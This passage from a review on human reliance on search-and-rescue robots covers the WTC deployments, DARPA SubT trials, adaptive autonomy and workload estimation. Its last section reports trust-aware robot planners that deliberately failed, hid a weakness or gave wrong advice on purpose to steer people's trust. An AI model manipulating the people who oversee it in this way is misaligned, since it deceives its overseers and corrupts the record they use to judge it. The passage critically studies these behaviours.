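Between 11 and 21 September, when people might still have been alive, rescuers called the robots out eight times and used them four times, in a total of eight voids. The robots spent an average of 6 minutes 44 seconds in each void, and never more than 25 minutes. One team spent most of a 12-hour shift waiting and searched for only 13 minutes, and both of its robots broke down.

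Runs this short leave little to delegate, since an operator who let a robot search alone for seven minutes would hardly have had time to do anything else. Rescuers also had no patience for long preparations and walked away from the robots several times. The teams learned to keep the robots switched on so that they could show a picture from inside the void within two minutes of a request.

The decision to send a robot could depend more on permits than on trust. On one shift, a crane had opened three tunnels that a rescuer could have crawled through. But the cranes were due to restart in 20 minutes, and getting permission for a person to enter would have taken longer, so the team sent a robot. Murphy puts the wait for a void to be declared safe at up to eight hours. In the cost comparison, that delay is part of e, the cost of searching in person.

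Searches could go poorly even when operators steered the robots by hand. Mark Micire, a member of Murphy's team, analysed the videotapes and found that the robot spent about 9 percent of an average run stuck on top of debris or in the wrong shape for the terrain. Operators of the smaller robots spent about 10 percent of the time adjusting the headlights, although they knew the camera would automatically cancel out the change. They said they were trying anything to get a better view.

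A more serious error was discovered only later, when firefighters in Florida reviewed the tapes. One video shows three sets of human remains, but the task force members had identified only one, despite watching it repeatedly at the site. Murphy attributes the error to the limits of human perception, especially in physically and mentally tired people. Fatigue probably contributed, but nobody measured it, and the firefighters in Florida also had the advantage of studying the tapes away from the pressure of the site. The operators had delegated only the physical danger to the robot, so the error was not a case of overreliance.

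### The Miami drill

Operators struggled with the same kind of picture during a rescue drill in Miami, where researchers recorded five robot deployments and classified what the operators said. Attempts to establish basic facts made up 54 percent of the operators' statements. Of all statements, 38 percent were about the robot's own condition and position, 13 percent about the surroundings, and 3 percent about the information gathered so far. Only 16 percent were about search strategy. The robots stood still 49 percent of the time.

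Operators made up for what they could not understand on the screen by talking to their teammates. Those who understood the situation better talked more about search strategy and the robot's location. The conversation may have improved their understanding, or they may have had more to say because they already understood the situation. The researchers came to think that one robot needs two people, one to drive it and one to interpret the picture. An operator who works this way delegates to a colleague rather than to the robot, which may be why separating partners raised workload so much in the simulated nuclear plant.

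### Sixteen search missions

Robots can now do much more of a search themselves. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, studied 16 missions based on the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Teams of robots had to find objects such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor in tunnels, caves and underground structures. The researchers used the system of the Australian team CSIRO Data61, which had tied for the top score in the 2021 final.

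Four of the missions were hour-long cave runs from an earlier event, in which operators steered by hand for 3.6 percent of the time. The other 12 were half-hour runs at a test site in Brisbane, with three or four ground robots and 16 hidden objects. In six of these, an operator could direct the robots in any way, from setting priorities to steering with a joystick. In the other six, the robots chose their own routes and the operator could not intervene.

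Even in the autonomous missions, the operator had to confirm everything the robots reported. The object detectors produced many false alarms, because making them stricter would have caused them to miss too much. The experiment therefore tested whether a person should direct the search, not whether a robot can decide what it has found. Each pair of missions below used the same operator and course:

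| Missions | Objects found when the operator could direct the robots | Objects found when the robots chose their own routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Total, out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

(Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, apparently because they counted two objects that the operator reported after time had run out.)

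One pair of missions accounts for seven of the 11 objects separating the totals. In mission 6, the robots failed to make progress beyond a narrow gap and left much of the course unexplored. One operator thought that steering a robot a short way past a chair, or setting a couple of waypoints, would have solved the problem. Another autonomous mission on the same course found 14 objects. The robots therefore usually did about as well alone as with direction, but occasionally did much worse. An operator could probably have caught this failure, because a map that has stopped growing is easier to notice than a survivor the robot has driven past.

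When operators could direct the robots, they mostly set tasks or priorities and let the robots work on them autonomously, which accounted for 70 percent of the mission time. For another 12 percent, the robots worked without any direction. Operators steered by hand for only a small share of the time, which Robinson and colleagues give as 7.6 percent in one part of the paper and 1.25 percent in another. Directed teams covered more ground than autonomous teams, 17,714 square metres against 15,937. They had two safety-related emergency stops and the autonomous teams had three, but these numbers are too small to show a difference in safety.

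Directing the robots took operators' attention away from what the robots had found. On average, operators took 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection when they could direct the robots, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could not. In mission 1, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator did not look at the image until almost 11 minutes into the mission. The operator had no reason to hurry, because a mannequin scored no more points than a rope, but a similar delay in a real search could be fatal.

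Operators also reported more mental demand, time pressure and effort when they could direct the robots. However, they always did the directed mission first and then watched the robots search the same course, with the objects in the same places. Familiarity could explain some of the lower workload and faster checking in the autonomous missions.

The missions provide little evidence about how well robots find survivors. The mannequin was probably one of the easier objects to find, since a robot detected it within six minutes in all 12 missions. Robinson and colleagues tested only two operators, both experts, and neither had to work through the night or climb over unstable rubble.

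### What the operators found demanding

In interviews after the missions, the operators said that using the joystick prevented them from doing anything else, including helping a second robot. They said unexpected behaviour, communication problems and short missions also added to their load. One operator said that trouble with the robots beforehand raised his stress and probably made him perform worse once the mission began.

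Some faults were also hard to notice. When one robot's motor failed, its operator could not tell until he checked on it and saw that it had not moved. Unnoticed problems like this caused the longest delays in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment. But safety staff followed every robot on foot and could stop it, and one operator said he left the worrying to them. At a real disaster, staff could not follow a robot into a void.

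Operators found it less stressful to watch the robots search on their own, but also frustrating, because they wanted to help. One operator was still responsible for reporting objects, but he reported several late because he had been watching the robots do "cool things".

Both operators had taken part in about 100 missions with this system, yet watching it work on its own raised their opinion of it. One said he might rely on it more in future. In an earlier cave run, operators who lacked confidence in the autonomy had taken over and damaged robots by causing them to roll over, which looks like underreliance. Mood could also affect the decision to take over. One operator wanted to intervene more often on a day when trouble with the robots had put him in a bad mood, though he also thought the course might have been harder.

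### Virtual and physical robots

Many of the experiments on delegation and monitoring used simulators, so it matters whether people treat a simulated robot as they would a real one. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Its 28 participants guarded computer servers in two campus buildings, half of them in the real buildings and half in an on-screen copy. They had to reach intruders in time and keep the servers from overheating. Small wheeled robots patrolled the server rooms, sent video to a monitoring room, and alerted the participant's phone when they detected an intruder.

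Neither trust ratings nor performance differed significantly between the groups, but with 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. In the last of three trials, average workload was 70 out of 100 in the real buildings and 58 on the screen. The real task was more physically demanding but less mentally demanding than the virtual one.

In the real buildings, one participant called the robots "glorified security cameras" and another called them "pagers". Participants in the virtual buildings more often called them assistants or teammates, even when complaining that a robot had missed an intruder. They also walked between the server rooms more often, while people in the real buildings mostly stayed in the monitoring room and watched the video. Some people in the real buildings wanted to see an intruder for themselves before an alert arrived.

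The screen version may have encouraged this patrolling for reasons unrelated to the robots. Dallas and colleagues matched each person's virtual walking speed to their real one, but several participants found it frustratingly slow, and some set off early to compensate. The researchers who analysed the interviews also knew each person's group, which could have influenced the differences they saw.

If the result holds for rescue, a simulator could be a fair guide to how highly people rate a robot but a poor guide to how they monitor it. People who check the video would catch different errors from people who wait for an alert, even if both groups gave the robot the same trust score. However, Dallas and colleagues cite an experiment by Horsch and colleagues in which people doing the same search-and-rescue tasks had similar awareness of the situation in real and virtual settings.

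Simulator results also don't seem to be biased in a consistent direction. People with real patrol robots were more inclined to verify the robots' reports, which suggests that simulators overstate reliance. But people in the evacuation experiments followed a physical robot much more readily than a simulated one, which suggests that simulators understate it.

### Recent deployments and trials

Operators still steer robots by hand at some real disasters. Gouin-Peyrot (2026) reports in *Au Venezuela : des robots serpents fouillent les décombres pour retrouver des survivants* that rescuers used remote-controlled snake robots to see further into the rubble after the earthquake in Venezuela on 24 June 2026. The shoebox-sized robots did the same job in 2001, but a snake robot's shape is better suited to narrow gaps.

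Dogs also searched the Venezuelan rubble. *Four-legged heroes* (Gonzalez and Freitas, 2026) describes Tsunami, a border collie cross that helped locate several trapped people. A search dog picks much of its own path, so rescue teams already accept a searcher that nobody steers. Since other people check what a dog has found, this suggests that teams object less to independent movement than to unverified results. Murphy expected teams to use robots much as they use dogs, with a handler who takes the robot to a void, sends it in, and moves on to the next void.

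Li, Katsiuba and colleagues (2024), in *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones*, tested two drones in two realistic firefighting exercises and then interviewed firefighters and bystanders. The drones communicated through lights, sound and a screen. Firefighters were comfortable with the visual signals, but audio instructions and the screen risked giving them too much information. They also thought exchanging messages with a drone during an emergency would take up memory they needed for other things.

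Li and colleagues had no doubt that the drones could do the practical work, but concluded that people still needed to supervise the drones' decisions. They expect autonomous drones to move firefighters towards supervisory roles. The exercises show what firefighters thought after working near such drones, which is better evidence than a survey about imagined ones, but they do not show how much firefighters would delegate when someone's life was at stake.

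Legged robots could reach places that wheeled and tracked robots cannot, but *Robots al rescate* (Rosero, 2026) still describes ANYmal, a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich, as support for future rescue missions.

The Austrian project EASIER aimed to study trust during work of this kind. Frering and colleagues planned a tracked or wheeled base with an arm that could clear debris from entrances, turn valves and handle dangerous objects. Operators would choose between assisted remote control and semi-autonomous operation. The team planned to estimate trust and mental load from gaze, reaction times and other signals, because questionnaires would interrupt a rescue. They also planned to test experienced rescue operators on a navigation task with faulty sensors and different obstacle layouts. Such an experiment would fill a large gap, but their 2022 paper has no results on trust in the finished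 system.

The table compares how much people delegated in these settings:

| Setting | Who chose the route | Who judged what was there |
|---|---|---|
| World Trade Center, 2001 | Operators | Operators and task force members |
| Miami drill | Operators | Operators and their teammates |
| Brisbane missions with direction | Mostly robots, following the operator's priorities | Robots suggested, the operator confirmed |
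| Brisbane missions without direction | Robots | Robots suggested, the operator confirmed |
| Firefighting exercises, 2024 | Drones, under the commander's authority | Drones reported, people supervised |
| Venezuela, 2026 | Operators | Rescuers |

At the two real disasters, people sent robots into danger but steered them and made the judgements themselves. The automated mapping flights at other disasters are an exception. In the exercises, people also let robots control much of their own movement, but never let a machine decide on its own whether someone was there.

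### Lost signals and lost robots

A bad radio link can prevent an operator from steering a robot as well as from delegating to it safely. The robot that searched the tunnels in place of a rescuer at the World Trade Center was the only wireless one used in the search for survivors. Its signal came and went for 1 minute 40 seconds. Seven minutes into the run, as the robot was returning, the connection failed completely. The operators tried to pull it out by its safety rope, but the rope broke and they never recovered the robot.

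Software that could drive the robot back into radio range might have saved it. Autonomy is therefore most useful when the link fails, although nobody can monitor the robot then. In the earlier numerical example, sending even an unwatched robot under the slab is better than sending a person.

The Brisbane robots could drive back towards the base to deliver their data, so an operator might not learn of a survivor until some time after a robot had found one. Robinson and colleagues had placed radio relays around the course beforehand. The robots could also drop relays, but only when an operator told them to. One operator said that when a relay failed to come online, he often could not send a robot where he wanted or get its data back.

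A cable avoids most of these problems, but someone has to handle it. On an average run at the World Trade Center, a second team member had to pull the cable 7.75 times to stop it tangling and used it 9.25 times to help the robot over obstacles or deeper into the rubble. Software that steered the robot would not have replaced this person.

Losing a robot can also delay later searches. When both robots failed during the 12-hour shift, two team members had to fetch a spare from a convention centre four miles away. In Brisbane, a four-legged robot that fell over could not get up. After one such fall, an operator decided he should always have sent another robot behind it.

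### Who has the authority to delegate

Someone other than the operator may decide whether to use a robot. At the World Trade Center, the leaders of the rescue task forces chose which robots and operators to take, and were responsible for the operators' safety. They preferred robots that were easy to operate, and rejected one that moved better in large voids because it was clearly still a prototype. They kept operators without field experience off the rubble pile. Until late September, robots also had to fit on the bus that took crews to the site.

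Fire crews have a similar hierarchy. In the procedures that Li and colleagues studied, a drone team works under the fire commander. Firefighters and commanders thought the drones' information could go to the whole crew, not only the commander. That might help a firefighter act sooner, but it would also give the crew more to read and listen to, and overload was already one of their main concerns.

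In most experiments on delegation, the same person decides whether to delegate, operates the controls and bears the consequences. In a rescue, a commander may decide to send a robot that they will never watch, while the operator decides how much of the driving to leave to it. The operator's trust would then explain only part of what happens.

### Declaring a void clear

Deciding that a void is empty is harder to delegate to a robot than deciding that someone is inside. Rescuers can catch a false alarm by checking before they dig, but if the robot misses a survivor and they accept the result, they move on and perhaps nobody looks again.

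Suppose that one void in five holds a survivor, and that a robot finds 85 percent of the survivors who are there. When it finds nobody, the chance that someone is inside falls from 20 percent to about 3.6 percent. If it reported 50 such voids as empty, about two would hold someone. A second search of the same quality would reduce the chance to about 0.6 percent, but only if the survivors missed by the first search were no harder than others for the second to find.

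The Brisbane missions suggest that two searches often miss the same things. The directed teams missed six objects, and the autonomous teams missed four of those six in the matching missions. Some objects were probably just hard to see or reach, as some survivors would be.

The robots were also poor at judging whether they had finished. In one autonomous mission, they kept exploring small corners while leaving a section of tunnel unsearched, and the operator could see the gap on the map. In the years after 2001, rescue workers refused to consider robots that would only report whether anyone was there. They were used to having several people check a finding. Even if better detectors made a robot's report more reliable, someone would still have to be responsible for the decision to leave.

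### Lack of practice with the robot

Rescuers at the World Trade Center had little chance to learn what the robots could do. None of the task forces knew about the technology, and many assumed that the robot teams had brought the much larger robots that bomb squads use. Murphy thinks this is partly why they probably used the robots too little, although the main reason was that the site offered few opportunities to search. Some task force members got hurried training in an evacuated building near the pile, in case they had to take a robot somewhere too dangerous for its usual operators.

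A few minutes of training may be enough to learn the controls, but not to learn how often the robot fails or what its failures look like. Even the Brisbane operators, after about 100 missions each, had underestimated what their robots could do alone. Someone who uses a robot for the first time at a disaster has much less experience to judge it by. They may choose remote control because it is the only mode whose results they can judge for themselves, even if the robot would search better on its own.

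## Ways to keep reliance appropriate when people are impaired

A tired or overloaded operator struggles to judge how closely to watch a robot. Some remedies have a rested team decide this beforehand, and others leave the decision to the robot's software or to a colleague. Nearly all of them have a drawback, because warnings, explanations and handovers take up attention that an impaired person may not have.

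### Setting limits in advance

Before a shift, a rested team can decide what the robot may do alone, what needs approval, and what should make it stop. At the void, the team might let the robot choose its own path but forbid it to push debris that could be holding up the slab. The operator then has fewer decisions to make under pressure and is less likely to delegate hastily or take the task back too late.

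A team can also set a minimum share of the robot's errors that the operator must catch. With the starting values in the earlier cost comparison, delegating is better than steering by hand only while the operator catches more than 60 percent of them. The team could estimate the operator's share by planting errors in drills, and agree to replace an operator who falls below the minimum.

Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, recommend that a robot either ask permission before departing from the plan or depart from it only under conditions people have agreed on beforehand. They did not test either rule, but their experiment shows why such conditions are hard to write. Participants on a virtual military mission had rehearsed a route over a bridge, but during the mission the robot took a shortcut across a dried-up riverbed. For half of the participants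 the shortcut saved two minutes, and for the other half it led into quicksand and the mission failed. A rule against detours would have prevented the failure, but it would also have prevented the time saving.

### Showing confidence and limits

An operator who knows only that a robot searches correctly 85 percent of the time can't tell which searches to recheck. Confidence ratings could help. Suppose the robot marks a fifth of its searches as doubtful, and is right in 37 percent of those and 97 percent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 85 percent, but a busy operator with time to recheck one search in five would cover 84 percent of the errors by choosing the doubtful ones, compared with 20 percent on average by choosing at random.

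People respond to this kind of information, as players of the delivery game responded to the vehicle's displayed record, but an overloaded operator may not take it in.

Confidence ratings do harm when they are wrong and the operator cannot tell. If the robot's software does not detect that dust is blocking its sensors, it may report with high confidence that a branch is empty. The operator would then skip checking the search that most needed it.

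### Giving reasons and reporting outcomes

Explanations address the underreliance that occurs when a person takes a task back because a robot's sensible action looks like a mistake. Kox and colleagues had 82 people, mostly students, follow a four-legged robot through the virtual mission while counting barrels that might be bombs. The robot was silent for half of them and gave the others short spoken updates. At the detour, it told the second group it had found a faster route because the river had dried up.

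Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. Ratings fell when the robot changed course silently but held steady when it explained the change, leaving a gap of 1.2 points that narrowed to 0.8 by the end. The explanations did not raise workload ratings or worsen the barrel counts. Some of the effect could have come simply from hearing a voice, though routine updates during the rehearsal had made no difference to trust.

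The robot gave the same explanation to participants whose mission would fail as to those whose mission would succeed, and both groups trusted it about equally until the failure. The explanation therefore kept trust up without helping participants tell a good detour from a bad one. A tired operator might accept a plausible explanation instead of checking. Participants also had to stay with the robot whatever they thought of it, so the experiment measured trust, not reliance.

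The outcome mattered at least as much as the explanation. After participants learned the result, those who had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those who had failed, and an earlier explanation did not soften the effect of failure. Reporting outcomes can therefore correct trust that is too high or too low, but a single outcome is poor evidence. A robot that succeeds half the time has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding on three attempts in a row. A running record would be a better guide, although in rescue work it would usually omit survivors who were never found.

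### Speech and lights in hurried teams

The way a robot delivers information also affects workload. In *Help or Hindrance* (2025), Tanjim, St. George and colleagues had 84 people in teams of three or four practise resuscitating a dummy. A robotic supply cart, which a researcher operated from behind, helped them find supplies and reminded them to give medication. Each team did three five-minute sessions. In one, the cart spoke the number of the right drawer and flashed its lights to remind the team about medication. In another, it used lights for the drawers and speech for the reminders. In the third, it gave no help.

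Workload was lowest with spoken drawer numbers and flashing reminders, and highest with no help. The researchers note that people can hear speech wherever they are standing, while lights help only those who can see the cart. A team could therefore easily miss a flashing reminder, which would leave them with less to do. The researchers did not measure whether teams gave the medication on time, so missed reminders could explain some of the low workload.

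Short messages worked better than polite ones. In pilot sessions, people searched the drawers while the cart was still saying "Kindly open drawer 1", so the researchers cut the message to "Drawer 1". Short messages would matter in a rescue too, since the firefighters worried about spoken instructions from drones.

Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments*, ran a second experiment with the cart at a hospital training event. The 115 participants treated a simulated infant in cardiac arrest while actors playing relatives cried and interrupted. Each team had a cart that spoke, a cart that flashed, or an ordinary cart. Participants reported less effort with the speaking cart than with either of the others.

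That result is less secure than the paper's abstract implies. The test across all the workload ratings was not significant (p = 0.086), and mental demand with speech was clearly lower only in comparison with lights. Only 45 people completed the workload survey. Each type of cart was tested in only four sessions, so one unusually chaotic session could have shifted an average.

Participants were slightly more frustrated with the robotic carts, though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers noticed that people sometimes asked for items that weren't in the cart, and the cart had no message to tell them so. One of the clinicians operating it suggested adding such a message. In an emergency, a robot that can't help should make that clear immediately so that people stop waiting for it.

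### Asking for help and handing tasks back

When a robot requests help, the operator does not have to notice the problem unaided, but the robot can request help only with problems it detects. If it drives past a survivor without detecting them, it will not request help, and an operator who is used to its requests may assume that nothing is wrong.

Requests for help also take up the operator's attention. In the earlier example, one person could handle an estimated four robots. If more cautious software made each robot ask for help after 30 seconds instead of 60, that estimate would fall to 2.5. Handing back a whole task takes even more attention, because the operator has to work out what the robot was doing. The robot should therefore stop somewhere safe, show its position and last few actions, and keep control until the operator accepts the task.

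People can be slow to ask for help. San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots*, hid one piece of a puzzle and had 20 people build it with a robot arm. Participants only had to say "need help" and a person in another room would answer. On average, they waited 2.1 minutes after realising they needed help, in a task that took about 26 minutes, and two never asked.

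Thirteen participants said they feared bothering the helper, and seven feared the helper would judge them. Seventeen expected no such difficulty in asking a robot, but they had only imagined one. Some thought immediate help would annoy them, and several preferred a hint to a complete solution. An overloaded operator might hesitate to call a colleague for similar reasons, and two minutes is a long delay if a robot is pushing against unstable debris.

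### Adaptive autonomy

Under adaptive autonomy, the robot takes on more work as the person's load rises, without the person having to ask. Sensors record signs of load, such as speech, heart rate or gaze. Software estimates the load from these signs, and a rule then moves tasks between the person and the robot. An error at any stage can move the wrong task, or move the right one at the wrong time.

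In *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems*, Fortune, Adams and Heard (2025) tried to estimate one part of workload, the demand of speaking, from a person's voice. Every second, their program analyses the latest five seconds of sound, measuring speaking rate, loudness, pitch and how much of it contains speech. A neural network turns these measurements into a score. They used recordings of 30 people doing NASA's simulated cockpit tasks, and tested the program on each person after training it on the other 29.

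They had no direct measure of speaking load to compare with the scores. Instead they used a model of the task script, which predicted when each person should be talking and how demanding it would be. Real people answered late, thought aloud or missed the cue altogether. The researchers therefore also calculated errors for only those moments when the script and the recording agreed on whether the person was speaking. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the average predicted load:

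| Condition | All moments | Moments when script and recording agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Too little to do | 398% | 113% |
| Normal load | 373% | 23% |
| Overload | 255% | 12% |

The 12 percent error in overload applies to favourable moments picked out using a script, which a rescue does not have. Those moments also include silences, which the program automatically scores as zero, so an operator who falls silent because of overload would also score zero. When the researchers trained the program on the cockpit recordings and tested it on 18 people doing disaster-response tasks beside a robot, the error was 61 percent even in the favourable moments. Fortune and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the script. They may be right, but then the comparison cannot show how accurate the program is.

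Other sensors could fill that gap. In the simulated nuclear plant, Kenan and colleagues recorded blink rate, facial temperature and skin conductance and displayed them live. *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026) describes a camera system for assembly work that distinguishes hesitation from frequent shifts of attention. The robot could respond to hesitation by passing parts more slowly, and to frequent shifts of attention by simplifying its instructions.

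Combining measures of a person's state helps only if the designer knows what to do when they conflict. *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions* (2026) found that self-ratings, bodily signals and performance each reflected different aspects of that state. A person may feel comfortable while their body shows strain, and neither sign alone is enough to decide whether the robot should take over.

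Even a fairly good estimate would cause many unnecessary takeovers if overload is uncommon. Suppose an operator is overloaded 20 percent of the time, and the software detects 80 percent of overload but raises a false alarm in 20 percent of normal periods. Half of its alarms would then be false, so the robot would often take over from someone who could do the work, and it would still miss a fifth of the overload.

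Early trials of adaptive assistance have had mixed results. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people remotely controlled two robot arms in three tasks. The group whose assistance adapted to their detected emotional state reported the fewest negative feelings in the two harder tasks. But this group had a higher average mental workload than the other two groups in the first and second tasks, and it rose from 6.20 to 8.00 between them. The paper attributes the general rise in workload partly to people adjusting to the assistance, and warns of friction when they do not realise control has shifted. The second task was also harder, which could explain the rise by itself.

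A robot that adapts to its user can also give that user more to monitor. *Control Without Control* (2026) reports on two assistive robots that adjusted to their users without explicit commands. All eleven participants who commented on workload said the robots reduced it. But in one of the two studies, people watched the robot more closely when its adjustments did not match what they expected. An operator needs to know that the robot has taken over part of the task, which part it has, and how to take it back.

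### When the robot takes over and nobody can check

Adaptive autonomy gives the robot more to do when its operator is least able to monitor it. Trials with a rested operator would therefore make adaptive autonomy look safer than it is, because a rested operator would correct more of the robot's failures than an impaired one.

The designer can limit the damage by choosing what the robot takes over. Holding the camera steady or logging radio messages relieves the operator, and mistakes there are usually easy to correct. Mistakes in deciding that a branch is empty are harder to correct, so the robot could search the branch while the operator is busy but mark it as unreviewed and save the video for someone to check before the team moves on. It could also stop and wait before any movement that could bring down debris.

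If a robot takes over a task and returns it at the same load score, the task would pass back and forth whenever the operator's score hovered around that value. Separate thresholds for takeover and return would prevent this, much as the gap between thresholds in Gao and Lee's model keeps a person in one mode. The robot also should not return a task just because the score has dropped, since the operator may be calmer but not yet caught up on what happened.

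### Second operators, rest and fresh supervisors

A colleague can check the robot while the operator does something else, as the two-person crews at disaster sites showed, but how much this helps depends on the colleague's condition. If two tired people each catch 20 percent of robot errors, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 36 percent, far less than one rested person who catches 80 percent. The tired pair would probably catch less than 36 percent when both watch the same dusty picture, because they would tend to miss the same errors. Each may also check less because they expect the other to notice.

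Handing supervision to a rested person addresses fatigue more directly. *Stress Propagation in Human-Robot Teams Based on Computational Logic Model* (Shmerko, Yanushkevich and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a robot that detects stress in a teammate should report it to the controllers and ask to continue with an unstressed person. The paper models stress as spreading between people like an infection. In the model, each person is either stressed or not, can recover and become stressed again, and the mission fails once a critical number are stressed.

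The model has no human data behind it, but it implies that a replacement who has been standing beside the stressed operator may be stressed as well. Someone who has been resting elsewhere would be a safer replacement, but would need longer to learn where the robot is and which branches it has searched. A handover during a difficult movement could be worse than leaving a tired operator in charge for another minute.

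The borrowed infection model treats recovery from stress as random, with a fixed average time. If that average were 20 minutes, 37 percent of people would still be stressed after a 20-minute break. Real recovery may follow another pattern, but a break schedule based on the average will bring some people back too early. Fatigue clears more slowly, as the drone pilots' deployments showed. A team would therefore do better to test whether someone is fit to supervise than to assume it from their hours of rest.

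### Working out who can back up each task

A replacement helps only if the team knows the replacement can do the task. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) presents a framework for planning this in advance. Its users divide a job into small tasks and consider three options for each: the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together. An option is feasible only if whoever would do the task has the skill and is willing, and outside factors, such as safety rules, allow it.

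The answers are used in a table to determine which of five arrangements are possible: the person alone, the person with machine support, the machine alone, the machine with human support, or both jointly. In the paper's cooking example, the machine is not allowed to hold a knife, so only the person can chop potatoes, and nobody can back them up. A rescue team that found such a task before a mission would know where it needs a second trained person.

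In a trial, two firefighters and three researchers spent 20 minutes using the table to plan how a robot could look for people in a burning building. Four of the five thought it would support planning. The group had trouble agreeing on who performs a task when a person steers a robot remotely, and one participant said they would not use the table in rapidly changing situations. That objection matters less if the team fills in the table beforehand.

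Its bigger weakness for impaired crews is that it leaves out how much load each arrangement would create, because experts said such figures would be very hard to obtain. Yes-or-no answers also hide gradual decline, since someone who can steer the robot only when rested gets the same tick as someone who can still steer it at five in the morning. A rescue team could fill in the table twice, once for a rested crew and once for the end of a long shift, and extend it to cover more than one person.

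### Robots that plan around a person's trust

A robot can also choose its actions partly for their effect on trust. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a robot arm clearing three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reached for an object, the person could let it continue or take the object themselves. The robot could not observe trust, so its software assigned a probability to each trust level from 1 to 7 and updated the probabilities during the task. It then chose the order of objects with the best expected total score, allowing for how each result would change the person's trust. The software modelled the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a general framework for planning when something important is hidden.

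The robot learned to start with the bottles, where a mistake would do no harm, and to leave the glass until last. The researchers tested it against a robot that ignored trust and started with the glass, with 201 people online and 20 people using a real arm. With the trust-planning robot, people stepped in to take the glass 31 percent less often online and 71 percent less often with the real arm. This was an improvement because the arm never dropped anything, so every intervention was unnecessary.

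If the arm were likely to drop the glass, the same increase in trust would do harm. The researchers simulated an arm that failed with the glass 90 percent of the time. A success earned 3 points, a failure lost 9, and an intervention scored zero, so letting the arm try would lose 7.8 points on average. A robot that planned for the best score first reached for the can to see whether the person would intervene. If the person did not, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would trust it less and take the glass themselves.

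A robot that planned to maximise trust rather than its score reached for the glass first, when people were most likely to step in and so would not see it fail. It kept their trust partly by hiding this weakness. It scored −1.65 on average, compared with −1.36 for the robot that planned to maximise its score. Failing on purpose would be a poor alternative in a rescue, because it would waste time and give the operator a false record to learn from. Telling the operator that the robot usually drops glasses would be simpler.

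Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found another kind of manipulation in a simulated search for threats. The robot advised a person whether to wear heavy protective gear before entering each site. When its software modeled distrustful people as doing the opposite of its advice, the robot sometimes gave wrong advice on purpose. Guo and colleagues corrected this by giving the robot a reward for gaining trust and shrinking that reward during the mission.

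In the simulation, the robot could gain trust only by giving advice that proved right, so the reward encouraged good advice. Real people also respond to other things, such as explanations. In the virtual military mission, the robot kept people's trust with one plausible sentence, even when its route was about to fail. A robot rewarded for gaining trust could learn to explain itself persuasively instead of performing better.

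Impairment also makes trust harder to estimate. In the simulated table-clearing task, the robot inferred that a person trusted it when they did not step in. An overloaded operator may not step in because they have not looked, and a robot that mistook this for trust could attempt the most dangerous part of a search while nobody was watching.
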